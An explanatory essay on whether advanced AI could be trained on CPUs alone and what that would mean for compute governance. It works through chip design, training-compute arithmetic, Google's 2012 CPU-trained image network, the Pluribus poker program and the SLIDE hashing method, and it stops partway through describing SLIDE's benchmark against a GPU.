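# Whether advanced AI could be built on CPUs alone, and what that would mean for governing AI through hardware

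## CPUs, AI chips and the case for governing AI through hardware

Compute governance means steering or limiting AI development through the hardware it runs on. Proposals include registers of powerful chips, compulsory reports on large training runs, and limits on how many chips a customer may link together. Most of them concern AI chips, which are graphics processing units (GPUs) and other processors designed mainly for the arithmetic of neural networks. They mostly leave out the central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose processor in every computer.

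Developers build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, using tens of thousands of AI chips or more. If CPUs could do the same work, a government that counted only AI chips might miss a frontier project. How seriously to take this possibility depends on how AI chips differ from CPUs, and by how much.

### How the two kinds of chip use their silicon

A CPU has to run any program quickly. In ordinary programs, an instruction often needs the result of the one before it, the path branches, and the next piece of data may be anywhere in memory. CPU designers therefore devote much of the chip to circuits that do no arithmetic for the program. Caches, which are small, fast memories, hold recently used data, and control logic predicts branches and reorders instructions to keep the arithmetic units busy. Designers first built GPUs to draw images, which requires applying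 the same calculation to many points independently. A GPU can therefore have thousands of simple arithmetic units, in groups that share one instruction.

In *Hurdles on the road to AGI*, the computer architect John Hennessy (2026) compares how silicon is divided in a core of Intel's Skylake CPU and in the second version of Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), which takes the GPU's specialisation further. Control logic fills 30 per cent of the CPU core and 2 per cent of the TPU. Arithmetic fills 21 per cent of the CPU core and 39 per cent of the TPU. The TPU's share for arithmetic is less than twice the CPU core's, so area alone cannot account for a gap in speed of a hundred times or more.

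Energy accounts for more of the difference between CPUs and AI chips. In Hennessy's table, multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes 1.1 picojoules, the control work for a single CPU instruction takes 20 to 40, and one access to main memory takes 1,300 to 2,600. An instruction that performs one multiplication therefore uses roughly 18 to 36 times as much energy on control as on the multiplication. If one instruction drives hundreds of multiplications, the control energy per multiplication becomes very small. Using each fetched number in hundreds of multiplications reduces the energy spent on memory access in the same way. Neural networks allow both savings because most of their work is multiplying large matrices.

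### A small matrix multiplication

A neural network stores what it has learned as weights, or parameters, in rectangular tables of numbers called matrices. To process text, the computer turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a list of numbers and multiplies that list by one weight matrix after another. In Falcon-7B, a language model with about seven billion parameters, the list has 4,544 numbers. One matrix in each of the model's 32 blocks measures 4,544 by 18,176 and holds about 83 million weights. The example comes from *Why (and how) matrix processing?* (2025) by José Moreira, who works on processors at IBM. He estimates that matrix arithmetic makes up more than 95 per cent of a language model's computation.

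Multiplying two 2×2 matrices by hand is enough to show the properties that matter. The first matrix has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the second has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Each entry of their product combines a row of the first with a column of the second.

| Entry of the result | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1, column 1 | 1×5 + 2×7 | 19 |
| Row 1, column 2 | 1×6 + 2×8 | 22 |
| Row 2, column 1 | 3×5 + 4×7 | 43 |
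| Row 2, column 2 | 3×6 + 4×8 | 50 |

No entry depends on any other, so a chip with enough arithmetic units can compute all four at once. It can do all eight multiplications simultaneously, and then the additions. Each input is also used twice. For example, the 1 is used to compute both 19 and 22, and the 5 is used to compute both 19 and 43.

With larger matrices both effects grow. Two matrices of N rows and N columns give N² independent results, and each input serves N times. The whole job takes about 2N³ operations on a quantity of data that grows only with N². Moreira counts the reading of both inputs plus the reading and writing of the result, and arrives at about N/2 operations for every number moved. At N = 1,000 that is 500 operations per number. (The chip has to cooperate: it copies blocks of the matrices into its own fast memory and gets full use out of them before it fetches more.)

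When a chip multiplies a matrix by a single list of numbers, though, it uses each weight for only one multiplication and one addition. The ratio therefore stays at about 2, however large the matrix is.

### Arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth

A processor cannot finish sooner than its arithmetic units can perform the operations, and it cannot finish sooner than its memory can deliver the data. The time for a job is therefore at least the larger of two quotients:

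- operations ÷ peak operations per second
- bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that the processor can read from memory

Whether arithmetic speed or memory bandwidth limits a job depends on how many operations the job performs per byte. Hennessy lists the seventh-generation TPU at 2,300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 7,370 billion bytes per second of memory bandwidth. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the roughly 312 operations per byte that a job has to perform to keep the chip's arithmetic units busy. A 16-bit number takes two bytes, so by Moreira's count, multiplying two N-by-N matrices reaches that threshold when N is about 1,250. Multiplying a matrix by a single list of numbers takes only about one operation per byte, and would use about 0.3 per cent of the chip's arithmetic capacity.

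The same division gives 77 for the TPU v2 of 2017, a quarter of the later figure. The trend holds across the industry. In *Trends in machine learning hardware*, the research organisation Epoch AI finds that the arithmetic speed of chips doubles about every 2.3 years while memory improves more slowly, a gap usually called the memory wall.

Training falls on the favourable side of the threshold, because a developer can put thousands of tokens through the same weights together, which turns many lists into one large matrix. Moreira cites batches of up to 15,360 for DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese language model. Inference, which means running a finished model, can fall on either side. The model can read a long question as one batch, but it writes its answer one token at a time, and for a single user each new token requires another pass over the weights. A CPU's handicap is therefore mainly the gap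 in arithmetic speed during training and the gap in bandwidth when writing answers for one user.

### Number formats, matrix units and utilisation

Three other factors help determine how fast a chip trains a model, and each can make a comparison between a CPU and an AI chip misleading.

Physical simulations generally need numbers of 64 bits (the format FP64), while neural networks tolerate much cruder ones, such as the 16-bit BF16 or the 8-bit whole numbers of INT8. Short numbers need smaller circuits and take fewer bytes to move. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that halving the precision roughly doubles a chip's throughput, and puts today's common AI formats at 8 or 4 bits, down from 32. A supercomputer's speed in FP64 and a GPU's speed in BF16 therefore measure different things, even though both appear as FLOP/s, floating-point operations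 per second. (FLOP, without the "/s", counts the operations themselves.)

A matrix unit is a circuit that multiplies small blocks of numbers in one instruction. Moreira's diagrams show that its gain comes from moving less data than a vector unit, the older kind of parallel circuit in CPUs. A vector unit does sixteen multiply-and-add steps by fetching three 512-bit operands and storing a fourth. A matrix unit does the same sixteen steps with two 128-bit operands, because it multiplies each of four numbers by each of four others and keeps the running totals in place. This cuts traffic to and from the processor's main registers from 2,048 bits to 256. AI chips rely on matrix units, and CPU makers have begun to add them too. Moreira calls IBM's POWER10 the first mainstream CPU to have one.

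A chip's useful speed also depends on utilisation, the share of its theoretical peak that a real run achieves. The analyst firm SemiAnalysis, quoted in Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking*, says real workloads almost never reach the peak. Chips spend time waiting for memory and for each other, and some matrices do not fit the block size the hardware is built for. By Moreira's figures, multiplying 5-by-5 matrices on a unit built for 8-by-8 blocks puts only 24 per cent of its operations to use. Large dense matrices achieve much higher utilisation, including on CPUs. A single POWER10 chip reaches 85 per cent of its peak, nearly 3 trillion operations per second, on Linpack, a standard test that solves large systems of equations. But Linpack on one chip is close to the easiest task for a processor, and the result does not show what thousands of linked CPUs would achieve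 in training.

### How much arithmetic training takes

Running a token through a model with P parameters takes about 2P operations, as Moreira notes, since each weight accounts for one multiplication and one addition. Training adds a backward pass, in which the computer works out how to adjust the weights. For every matrix multiplication of the forward pass there are two of the same size in the backward pass. One finds how the error depends on the weights, and the other finds how it depends on the layer's inputs, so that the calculation can continue into the layer before. That adds 4P operations per token and gives the usual approximation:

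training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters to process each token, so the formula includes only those parameters.

For a model with 7 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens of text, the formula gives 6 × 7 billion × 1 trillion, or 4.2 × 10²², operations. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, peaks at about 989 trillion BF16 operations per second. Assuming 40 per cent utilisation, one H100 would need about 3.4 years to train the model, and a thousand would need about 30 hours. With processors a hundred times slower, at the same utilisation, training would take 100,000 of them to finish in 30 hours, and a thousand would need about four months.

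The formula contains no term for the type of processor. The operations are ordinary multiplications and additions, which any CPU can perform. The choice of chip affects the number of machines, the time, the electricity and the cost.

### Why hardware attracts regulators

The fullest case for compute governance is *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a paper by nineteen researchers from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, several universities and other organisations. It starts from the observation that the most capable models have generally been those trained with the most compute. Anyone who wants to influence such models could try to control the data, the algorithms, the skilled people or the computing hardware. The paper argues that hardware is much the easiest of these to govern, for four reasons.

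Large-scale compute is detectable. Sastry and colleagues describe clusters of tens of thousands of chips in buildings the size of several football fields, and calculate that 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts before networking, storage and cooling. Compute is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. An algorithm, by contrast, cannot be withdrawn once it is published, and Sastry and colleagues cite the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption method. Chips are also quantifiable, since an inspector can count them and check their speed and memory, which is hardly possible with talent.

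The remaining property is a concentrated supply chain. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and Nvidia held over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre GPUs. In late 2026, Epoch AI described much the same bottlenecks and added that three companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Chip design is less concentrated when all AI chips are counted, not only GPUs. Nvidia accounted for about half of the AI chips sold by late 2025 and over 66 per cent of the computing capacity, with Google second. Huawei, which US export controls cut off from TSMC, supplied about 6 per cent of 2025's AI chips through a separate manufacturing chain.

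Sastry and colleagues think these properties would help governments see who is developing advanced AI, influence who gets the means to develop it, and enforce rules. They also concede that a data centre might be underground or inside another industrial site, and that even when one is visible, observers can't tell from the outside whether its machines are training a model or doing something else.

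### The premise about specialised chips

All of this assumes that frontier AI needs specialised chips. Sastry and colleagues define AI chips as high-end data-centre chips aimed at AI uses, and they recommend leaving non-AI compute out of governance. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a shorter summary of that paper, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues explain the recommendation as a way to limit the harm that such controls could do to privacy and civil liberties. That is a good reason for a narrow scope, but a narrow scope only works if nobody can develop frontier AI on the hardware it leaves out. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that training on lower-quality compute, if it became practical, might make AI development harder to detect.

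If CPUs did suffice, some of the four properties would hold up better than others. A less efficient CPU cluster would draw more power for the same model, so the site would be easier to spot, though harder to tell from an ordinary data centre. Inspectors could still measure CPUs, but they would have far more of them to count. Exclusion would weaken most, because a government can hardly withhold a product that businesses everywhere already own. *Compute Governance*, a post on the AI safety discussion site Alignment Forum, points to the second-hand market, which is much larger for ordinary processors than for AI chips. It also notes that Intel and AMD dominate the design of leading CPUs, so some concentration would remain.

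The post also notes that proposals for compute governance consistently assume a need for leading-edge AI hardware, and questions whether such hardware is "necessary or merely convenient" for cutting-edge research. The textbook chapter MLSysBook's *AI Acceleration* takes the opposite view, that without specialised processors the demands of machine learning would be "economically and physically infeasible". But the chapter supports this with a CPU speed of 100 billion operations per second, taken from a 2017 source. The POWER10 result above is nearly thirty times higher, in the more demanding 64-bit format.

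### The thousandfold figure

The policy literature mostly takes its numbers from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET's *AI Chips* (Khan and Mann, 2020) concluded that AI chips are "tens or even thousands of times" faster and more efficient than CPUs at training and running AI models. It attributes this advantage to parallel calculation, low-precision numbers, faster memory access and purpose-built programming languages. Khan and Mann argue that using CPUs, or even older AI chips, would raise training costs by orders of magnitude and make it "virtually impossible" to stay at the frontier. Their argument is about money and time; they do not say that CPUs are incapable of the calculation, and they acknowledge that CPUs handle some simpler AI tasks.

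They compared CPUs with three families of chip: GPUs, field-programmable gate arrays (whose circuits a user can reconfigure after manufacture) and application-specific chips such as the TPU. A companion brief, *Why AI Chips Matter* (Khan, 2020), separates the effects of chip design and manufacturing technology. Specialised design makes a chip 10 to 1,000 times more cost-effective for training than an ordinary chip such as a CPU. Recent manufacturing technology contributes at least another factor of 10 over old technology. Multiplying the two factors gives Khan's headline range of 100 to 10,000. Modern CPUs also use recent manufacturing technology, so specialised chips have only the 10 to 1,000 times advantage over them.

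That is still a very wide range. Khan and Mann estimate that a leading training run costs tens of millions of dollars. Ten times as much would be hundreds of millions, which a large company or government could pay, and a thousand times would be tens of billions.

How far AI chips outperform CPUs depends heavily on the chip and the task. Google's first TPU, announced in 2016, delivered 80 times the performance per watt of contemporary CPUs and 30 times that of contemporary GPUs, according to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026). These ratios imply that the GPUs delivered less than three times the performance per watt of the CPUs. The comparison covers inference only, so the gap in training could still be larger, but it suggests that AI chips vary too much for a single multiplier to describe their advantage over CPUs.

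Khan and Mann also equated the thousandfold advantage with 26 years of CPU improvement under Moore's Law, the long-standing trend by which the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years. A factor of 1,000 is almost exactly ten doublings, so they must have assumed one doubling every 2.6 years. *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture* (2019) reports that CPU performance doubled every 1.5 years from 1985 to 2003 and every 2 years from 2003 to 2010, and cites an expectation of one doubling in 20 years from then on. At those rates, ten doublings would take 15, 20 or 200 years. Because the time depends so heavily on the assumed rate, the thousandfold figure is more useful than the 26 years.

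The number is also old, since both CSET papers date from April 2020, before server CPUs with matrix units were on the market. Khan and Mann were comparing chips designed for neural network arithmetic with CPUs that had no circuits designed for it. AI chips have also improved a great deal since then, so the 2020 figures don't show whether the gap has narrowed or widened.

### Possible, affordable, general-purpose

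Whether a frontier model could be trained on CPUs is partly a question of technical feasibility and partly one of cost, and the two call for different evidence. CPUs can do the necessary arithmetic, but a training run also needs memory, networks and software that keep working across a very large number of machines. The best evidence on that comes from systems people have already built. Whether anyone could afford the run depends on prices, electricity, utilisation and how long the developer is willing to wait. A government that already has a supercomputer may reach a different answer from a company that has to buy every chip.

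The last question is whether the CPU is still general-purpose hardware. Engineers can speed up a CPU for AI by adding matrix units and high-bandwidth memory, the same features that make AI chips fast. Such a CPU can still run ordinary software, but a regulator could measure its matrix arithmetic and put it on the same list as a GPU, which would be impractical for every office server. A frontier model trained on ordinary servers would undermine the premise of compute governance, while one trained on CPUs with large matrix units might only mean that the definition of an AI chip needs rewriting.

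## Google's 2012 image network and the poker program Pluribus

In 2012, Google used ordinary CPUs to train the largest neural networks in the published literature. A year later, researchers at Stanford and Nvidia matched that work on three machines with GPUs, and developers of large networks have mostly used GPUs and other AI chips ever since. In 2019, two researchers trained Pluribus, a program that beat professionals at six-player poker, on a single CPU server. Google's networks and Pluribus were both leading AI systems trained on CPUs, but they relied on very different kinds of calculation, which affected how much a GPU would have helped.

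### Google's network on 1,000 machines

In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) asked whether a network could learn to recognise faces from unlabelled images. They trained an autoencoder on one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos. An autoencoder is a network that turns an image into features and then rebuilds the image from them. Training adjusted the network's weights to reduce the error in the rebuilt image, with a penalty for having many features active at once. The network had nine layers and about a billion weights, compared with around 10 million in other large networks at the time. Training took three days on 1,000 machines with 16 CPU cores each, or about 1.15 million core-hours.

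Researchers were already using GPUs for smaller networks. *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks* (Dean, Corrado and colleagues, 2012) describes DistBelief, the software Google built to train large models on clusters of thousands of machines. Google's researchers chose CPUs partly because a GPU typically had less than 6 gigabytes of memory and sped up training only a little when the model did not fit. A billion 32-bit weights fill 4 gigabytes before the computer stores any intermediate results.

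DistBelief divided both the model and the data across machines. Each neuron in the first layer took input from a window of only 18 by 18 pixels, so Le and colleagues could give the left side of the image to one machine, the middle to another and so on. Machines then had to exchange only the values needed for a neighbour's windows. One copy of the model occupied 169 machines. The researchers ran five copies, on 845 machines in total, and gave each a fifth of the training images.

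The copies shared what they learned through parameter servers, machines that held the current weights in 256 partitions. In the simplest version, each copy repeats three steps:

1. It fetches the current weights from the parameter servers.
2. It processes a batch of images (100 in this case) and computes the gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each weight to reduce the error.
3. It sends the gradient back, and the servers adjust the weights.

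No copy waits for the others, so a slow or broken machine delays only its own copy. However, a copy often computes its gradient from weights that another copy has since changed. Dean and colleagues admit that little theory supports doing this with deep networks, but they found that it worked very well in practice.

Spreading the work still wasted much of the hardware. A similar image network with 1.7 billion weights ran about 12 times as fast on 81 machines as on one, roughly 15 per cent of a perfect speed-up. A speech network of 42 million weights, with every neuron connected to all those in the next layer, ran fastest on eight machines, at 2.2 times the speed of one. With more machines it slowed down, because the added communication took more time than the extra cores saved. The weight matrices of language models are also fully connected, so their developers cannot reduce communication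 by connecting each neuron to only a small part of the previous layer.

Dean and colleagues still trained the speech network to the same accuracy in less than a tenth of the GPU's time by running many copies at once on a CPU cluster. But they compared the cluster with a single GPU and set no common budget, so the result shows how fast CPUs could train the network for someone who already had thousands of them.

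### What the network learned

After training, Le and colleagues tested each neuron on 37,000 pictures, about a third of them faces. The best neuron told faces from other images with 81.7 per cent accuracy. Always answering "no face" would score 64.8 per cent, and the best of 100,000 simple filters scored 74 per cent. When the researchers removed pictures with faces from the training set, the best neuron's accuracy fell to 72.5 per cent, which suggests that it had learned from the faces. Other neurons responded to cats and human bodies, with accuracies of about 75 and 77 per cent.

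The researchers then trained the network further on labelled pictures from ImageNet, a large public collection. The network identified the correct category, out of about 22,000, 15.8 per cent of the time, compared with 9.3 per cent for the best earlier system. Without the earlier training on unlabelled YouTube images, the same network reached 13.6 per cent. About two thirds of the improvement therefore came from the large network and its training on labelled images, and the rest came from the YouTube training.

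### The same work on three machines with GPUs

In *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013) set out to do the same work with hardware that other researchers could buy. Their team included Andrew Ng, who had also worked on Google's network. Each server held four GTX 680 consumer graphics cards, each capable of about a trillion operations per second. Three of these servers could train a network of Google's size in a couple of days. The equipment costs below come from The Register (2013), and the lower one is presumably for the three-server system.

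| | Google | Coates and colleagues, smaller network | Coates and colleagues, larger network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | about 1 billion | 1.8 billion | 11.2 billion |
| Machines | 1,000 | 3 | 16 |
| Main processors | 16,000 CPU cores | 12 GPUs | 64 GPUs |
| Training time | 3 days | a couple of days | about 3 days |
| Best accuracy on faces | 81.7% | 88.2% | 86.5% |
| Equipment cost | about $1 million | about $20,000 | not reported |

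In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained AlexNet, the image classifier that convinced many researchers that deep learning was valuable, on two GPUs in one machine. Coates and colleagues wanted to use more than one server, which required solving two problems.

A GPU could compute the gradient for 250 million weights in milliseconds per image, but copying that gradient to another server over ordinary Ethernet took at least eight seconds. The team therefore bought InfiniBand, a much faster kind of network, and gave each GPU its own part of the model.

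The calculation also suited GPUs badly at first. Each neuron saw only a small window, so the matrix of weights was mostly zeros, and the first version of the code reached 300 billion operations per second on cards capable of more than a trillion. The researchers then changed the neural network so that blocks of neurons shared one window, which made each block a small dense matrix multiplication, with few zeros. The GPUs did well partly because of this redesign, which raised the speed of the main operations to between 700 and 890 billion per second, compared with 1,080 billion for an ordinary dense multiplication.

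At the quoted prices, Google's system cost about 50 times as much as the GPU system, which falls within Khan's range of 10 to 1,000 times for the advantage of specialised chips. The ratio is rough because it relies on a press estimate, the two teams trained somewhat different networks, and part of Google's expense came from poor scaling across many machines. Cheaper computing also did not lead directly to better results. The network with 11.2 billion weights was slightly worse at faces than the one with 1.8 billion, and Coates and colleagues concluded that networks of this size might need new algorithms.

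The 2017 blog post *Google DistBelief paper* describes DistBelief's performance as long surpassed and notes that the system did not support training distributed over GPUs. The idea of the parameter server remained in use after DistBelief.

### A poker champion for $144

In six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, each player holds two private cards, up to five shared cards appear over four rounds of betting, and a player may raise by any amount up to all their chips. A good player has to act without knowing the opponents' cards or revealing their own. Brown and Sandholm (2019) report in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that they computed Pluribus's basic strategy in eight days on one server with 64 CPU cores, using less than 512 gigabytes of memory. They put the total at 12,400 core-hours, which would have cost about $144 at cloud prices of the time. (Fortune (2019) gave 128,400 core-hours,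 but 64 cores running for eight days come to 12,288.) Their *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019) confirms that they used no GPUs at any point.

Google's image network took about 93 times as many core-hours as Pluribus. Pluribus is more usefully compared with Libratus, an earlier two-player poker program by the same researchers. Libratus needed around 15 million core-hours, according to the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center, whose machine the researchers used for both programs. That is about 1,200 times as many as Pluribus needed two years later for a harder game. Both programs ran on CPUs, so most of the saving must have come from better algorithms.

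### Learning by regret

No computer could store a separate strategy for every situation in this game, so Brown and Sandholm simplified it. They limited the program to between one and 14 raise sizes at each decision. For each betting round after the first, they sorted the possible card combinations into 200 groups, and the program treats all hands in a group alike. The simplified game had about 665 million sequences of actions, of which training reached 414 million.

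Pluribus learned by playing against copies of itself, starting with random moves. The method is called counterfactual regret minimisation. For each action at each decision, the program keeps a running total, the regret, of how much better or worse that action would have done than the current strategy. One round of learning goes as follows:

1. The program picks one of the six players as the learner and deals a hand.
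2. At each of the learner's decisions, it tries every available action and plays out the rest of the hand, drawing the cards and the other players' moves at random according to their current strategies.
3. It averages the results, weighting each action by its current probability. It then adds to each action's regret the difference between that action's result and the average.
4. From then on it chooses actions in proportion to their regrets, counting negative regrets as zero. If no regret is positive, it chooses all actions equally often.

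The program then repeats this with another player as the learner. The table follows one decision through two visits, with invented results in dollars.

| | Fold | Call | Raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability on first visit | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Result of each action | −100 | 50 | 110 |
| Regret afterwards | −120 | 30 | 90 |
| Probability on second visit | 0% | 25% | 75% |
| Result of each action | −100 | 70 | 30 |
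| Regret afterwards | −260 | 60 | 80 |
| Probability on third visit | 0% | 43% | 57% |

On the first visit, raising brings in 110 and the average result is 20, so the regret for raising goes up by 110 − 20 = 90. By the second visit, the other players have changed their strategies, and raising brings in only 30. The average is now 40, so the regret for raising falls by 10 and the program shifts towards calling.

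In a two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, the average of all the strategies this procedure uses provably approaches a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing theirs alone. A player who follows an equilibrium strategy in such a game cannot lose on average, provided the rules favour neither side. Neither guarantee holds with six players, so Pluribus might have learned a poor strategy, and only matches could show whether it had.

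Two refinements saved time. The program gave less weight to its early, nearly random rounds, which Brown and Sandholm suspect made learning about three times as fast. It also skipped actions with very negative regret in 95 per cent of rounds, which perhaps doubled the speed again.

During a match, Pluribus follows the stored strategy in the first betting round and usually computes a more detailed one for each later situation. Searching to the end of the hand would take too long with several players, so the program stops early and assumes that each remaining player will continue with one of four strategies. These are the stored strategy and three versions of it, one that folds more often, one that calls more often and one that raises more often. Brown and Sandholm call this the improvement that made six-player poker possible, and estimate that it cut the computation and memory needed by a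 factor of at least 100,000. Each search took between 1 and 33 seconds on two CPUs. AlphaGo, the program that beat a leading Go professional in 2016, used 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs during play.

### The matches against professionals

Thirteen professionals, each with more than $1 million in career winnings, played five at a time against one copy of Pluribus. They played 10,000 hands over 12 days and shared $50,000 according to how well they did. Pluribus won an average of 0.048 big blinds per hand, with a standard error of 0.025. The big blind, a compulsory bet, was $100, so the profit came to about $4.80 a hand. Brown and Sandholm consider this a very high win rate against such opponents.

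Poker involves so much luck that even 10,000 hands are a small sample. Brown and Sandholm used a statistical correction that removes part of the luck, for example by allowing for the cards dealt, and reduces the variance about ninefold. The 95 per cent confidence interval still runs from roughly −1 to 97. They tested only whether Pluribus was profitable and got a p-value of 0.028. A two-sided test, which also allows for the possibility that it was losing, would give about 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

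In a separate experiment, two professionals, Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias, each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. The copies won 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 15 and a p-value of 0.014. Ferguson's loss on its own was not statistically significant. Together, the two experiments make luck an unlikely explanation for the program's profit, though the size of its advantage remains uncertain. Pluribus's results stayed fairly steady over the 12 days, which suggests that the professionals did not find a weakness to exploit.

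### Why regret minimisation suits CPUs

The published pseudocode for Pluribus shows that its computation is very unlike matrix multiplication. The main routine calls itself at every point in the hand, and its next step depends on whether the hand is over, a card is due, or the learner or another player has to act. One random draw may end the hand, while another leads to many further decisions. Each CPU core can follow its own path, so 64 cores can play 64 different hands at once. On a GPU, units that share an instruction would have to wait for each other whenever their hands needed different steps.

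Access to memory is just as irregular, because each decision requires a few entries from a different part of a large table than the last one did. If the program keeps a four-byte regret for each of the 414 million action sequences and each of 200 groups of cards, the table takes up about 330 gigabytes, which is consistent with the reported memory use and more than any single GPU of 2019 could hold.

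There is also very little arithmetic to speed up. With three possible actions, each visit to a decision takes about as many operations as two columns of sums in the worked example. The program uses each number it fetches from memory in only a few operations.

Still, an algorithm can be rewritten to suit a different kind of chip. In *GPU-Accelerated Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, Kim (2024) rewrote regret minimisation as a series of matrix and vector operations, much as Coates and colleagues had reworked Google's network. On a GPU, this ran up to about 204 times as fast as the C++ code in OpenSpiel, a public library of game-playing algorithms. It also used more memory, a serious drawback for a game whose regrets already fill hundreds of gigabytes. Because OpenSpiel is a general library, Kim's figure does not show how a GPU would compare with code as specialised as that of Pluribus.

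Li and Huang (2026), in *Real-Time Parallel Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, still call regret minimisation the dominant family of methods for large games with hidden information, and they propose a way to run it in parallel when a program has only seconds to decide. Other researchers have instead tried to remove enough dense arithmetic from neural networks to make CPUs competitive.

### Why poker is a poor guide to general AI

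Poker is well suited to regret minimisation. Its rules are exact, so a program can play out an alternative move and calculate what it would have earned. Researchers can reduce the choices at each decision to a short list, and every hand ends with a score in dollars. During training, the program has access to the strategies of all six players because it plays all of them. There is no complete simulator or short list of possible moves for writing software or answering legal questions.

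Much of what let Pluribus use so little computing power is also specific to poker. Brown and Sandholm chose the raise sizes by hand, guided by what earlier versions had used, and grouped the cards by features that matter only in poker. The finished table of strategies would be useless for chess or translation. A language model, by contrast, applies the same weights to many different tasks, using dense matrix multiplication.

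Cheap training on CPUs is not typical even of game-playing programs. Fortune reported that DeepMind trained AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that also learned by playing against itself, on more than 5,000 of Google's specialised chips. It used this hardware because AlphaZero relies on a neural network to judge positions.

Pluribus shows that a program can surpass people at a difficult but narrow task on hardware that no proposal for compute governance would cover. Google's network is the closer precedent for frontier models, because developers still train them by computing gradients through very large matrices. Google's network set the record in 2012 using CPUs, but a year later CPUs were already the more expensive way to train such a network.

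## SLIDE: training neural networks on CPUs by hashing

In 2019, researchers at Rice University and Intel trained a neural network with about 100 million weights faster on a CPU server than on a V100, then one of Nvidia's leading GPUs. Their program, SLIDE (Sub-LInear Deep learning Engine), saved time by skipping more than 99 per cent of the multiplications in the network's largest layer, rather than by making the CPU better at multiplying matrices. In *SLIDE*, Chen, Medini and colleagues (2019) presented this as the first evidence that a clever algorithm on a CPU could beat the best hardware for deep learning. If the result held for AI in general, it would undermine the case for governing AI through specialised chips.

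### How hashing finds the active neurons

Each neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the products. The sum is large when the inputs and weights follow a similar pattern, but for most neurons it is small or negative. A standard program computes every sum because it has no way to identify the ones that matter beforehand. SLIDE estimates which sums will matter before computing them, using locality-sensitive hashing, a technique for finding similar items in large collections.

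A hash function turns a list of numbers into a short code. A locality-sensitive hash function is more likely to give two lists the same code if they are similar. Simhash, one of the functions in SLIDE, randomly adds or subtracts each number and keeps only the sign of the total. In the toy example below, the first sign in the code is the sign of the first number minus the second, and the second is the sign of their sum.

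| | Numbers | Difference | Sum | Code | Product with the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | (3, 1) | 2 | 4 | + + | |
| Neuron A | (2, 1) | 1 | 3 | + + | 7 |
| Neuron B | (−1, 2) | −3 | 1 | − + | −1 |
| Neuron C | (1, −2) | 3 | −1 | + − | 1 |

Neuron A has the same code as the input and by far the largest product. SLIDE would compute A and treat the other two as zero.

A code can mislead, so SLIDE uses many of them. Let p be the probability that one random hash function gives the input and a neuron's weights the same value. For Simhash, p depends on the angle between the two lists: it is 0.5 when they are at right angles, meaning unrelated, and 0.9 when they are 18 degrees apart. SLIDE joins K hash values into one code and stores every neuron under its code in a hash table. It builds L such tables, each with different random functions. All K values match with probability p^K, so a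 neuron stays hidden in one table with probability 1 − p^K and in all L tables with probability (1 − p^K)^L. The chance of finding it in at least one is therefore:

retrieval probability = 1 − (1 − p^K)^L

When K = 6, L = 20 and p = 0.9, a single table returns the neuron 53 per cent of the time, and the chance that all 20 tables miss it is below one in a million. When p = 0.5, a single table returns it once in 64 tries, and at least one of the 20 returns it about 27 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues used longer codes and more tables, which filter out unrelated neurons better.

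| p | K = 6, L = 20 | K = 9, L = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 0.7 | 92% | 87% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 9% |
| 0.3 | 1.4% | 0.1% |

These figures assume the program searches every table. SLIDE searches the tables in random order and stops once it has enough neurons, so it misses more of the good neurons. Chen and colleagues also tried collecting candidates from all the tables and keeping those that turned up most often. This took orders of magnitude longer and made a negligible difference to how the network learned.

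### One round of training

SLIDE first gives the network random weights and files every neuron in the hash tables. Then, for each training example:

1. It hashes the input to a layer and looks up the neurons with matching codes.
2. It computes only those neurons and treats the rest as zero. In the final layer, it divides the probability among the selected answers alone.
3. It compares the output with the correct answer and sends the error back through the selected neurons, adjusting only the weights that connect them.
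4. From time to time it moves neurons to new places in the tables, because their weights have changed. In the experiments it did this first after 50 rounds and then at growing intervals, since weights change most early in training.

If a fraction s of the neurons in every layer is active, step 3 involves only a fraction s² of the weights between two layers. With 1 per cent active, that is one weight in 10,000.

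SLIDE runs the examples in a batch on separate CPU threads, which update the shared weights without waiting for one another. The threads seldom change the same weights at the same time, because different examples mostly select different neurons. Google's DistBelief also allowed unsynchronized updates, but between machines.

### The race against a V100

Chen and colleagues tested SLIDE on two public data sets. On Amazon-670K, the network predicts from a product's description which of 670,091 other products a customer might want. On Delicious-200K, it chooses from 205,443 labels for web bookmarks. Both networks had a single hidden layer of 128 neurons. The researchers ran SLIDE on a server's 44 CPU cores and trained the same networks on its one V100 GPU with TensorFlow, Google's standard software.

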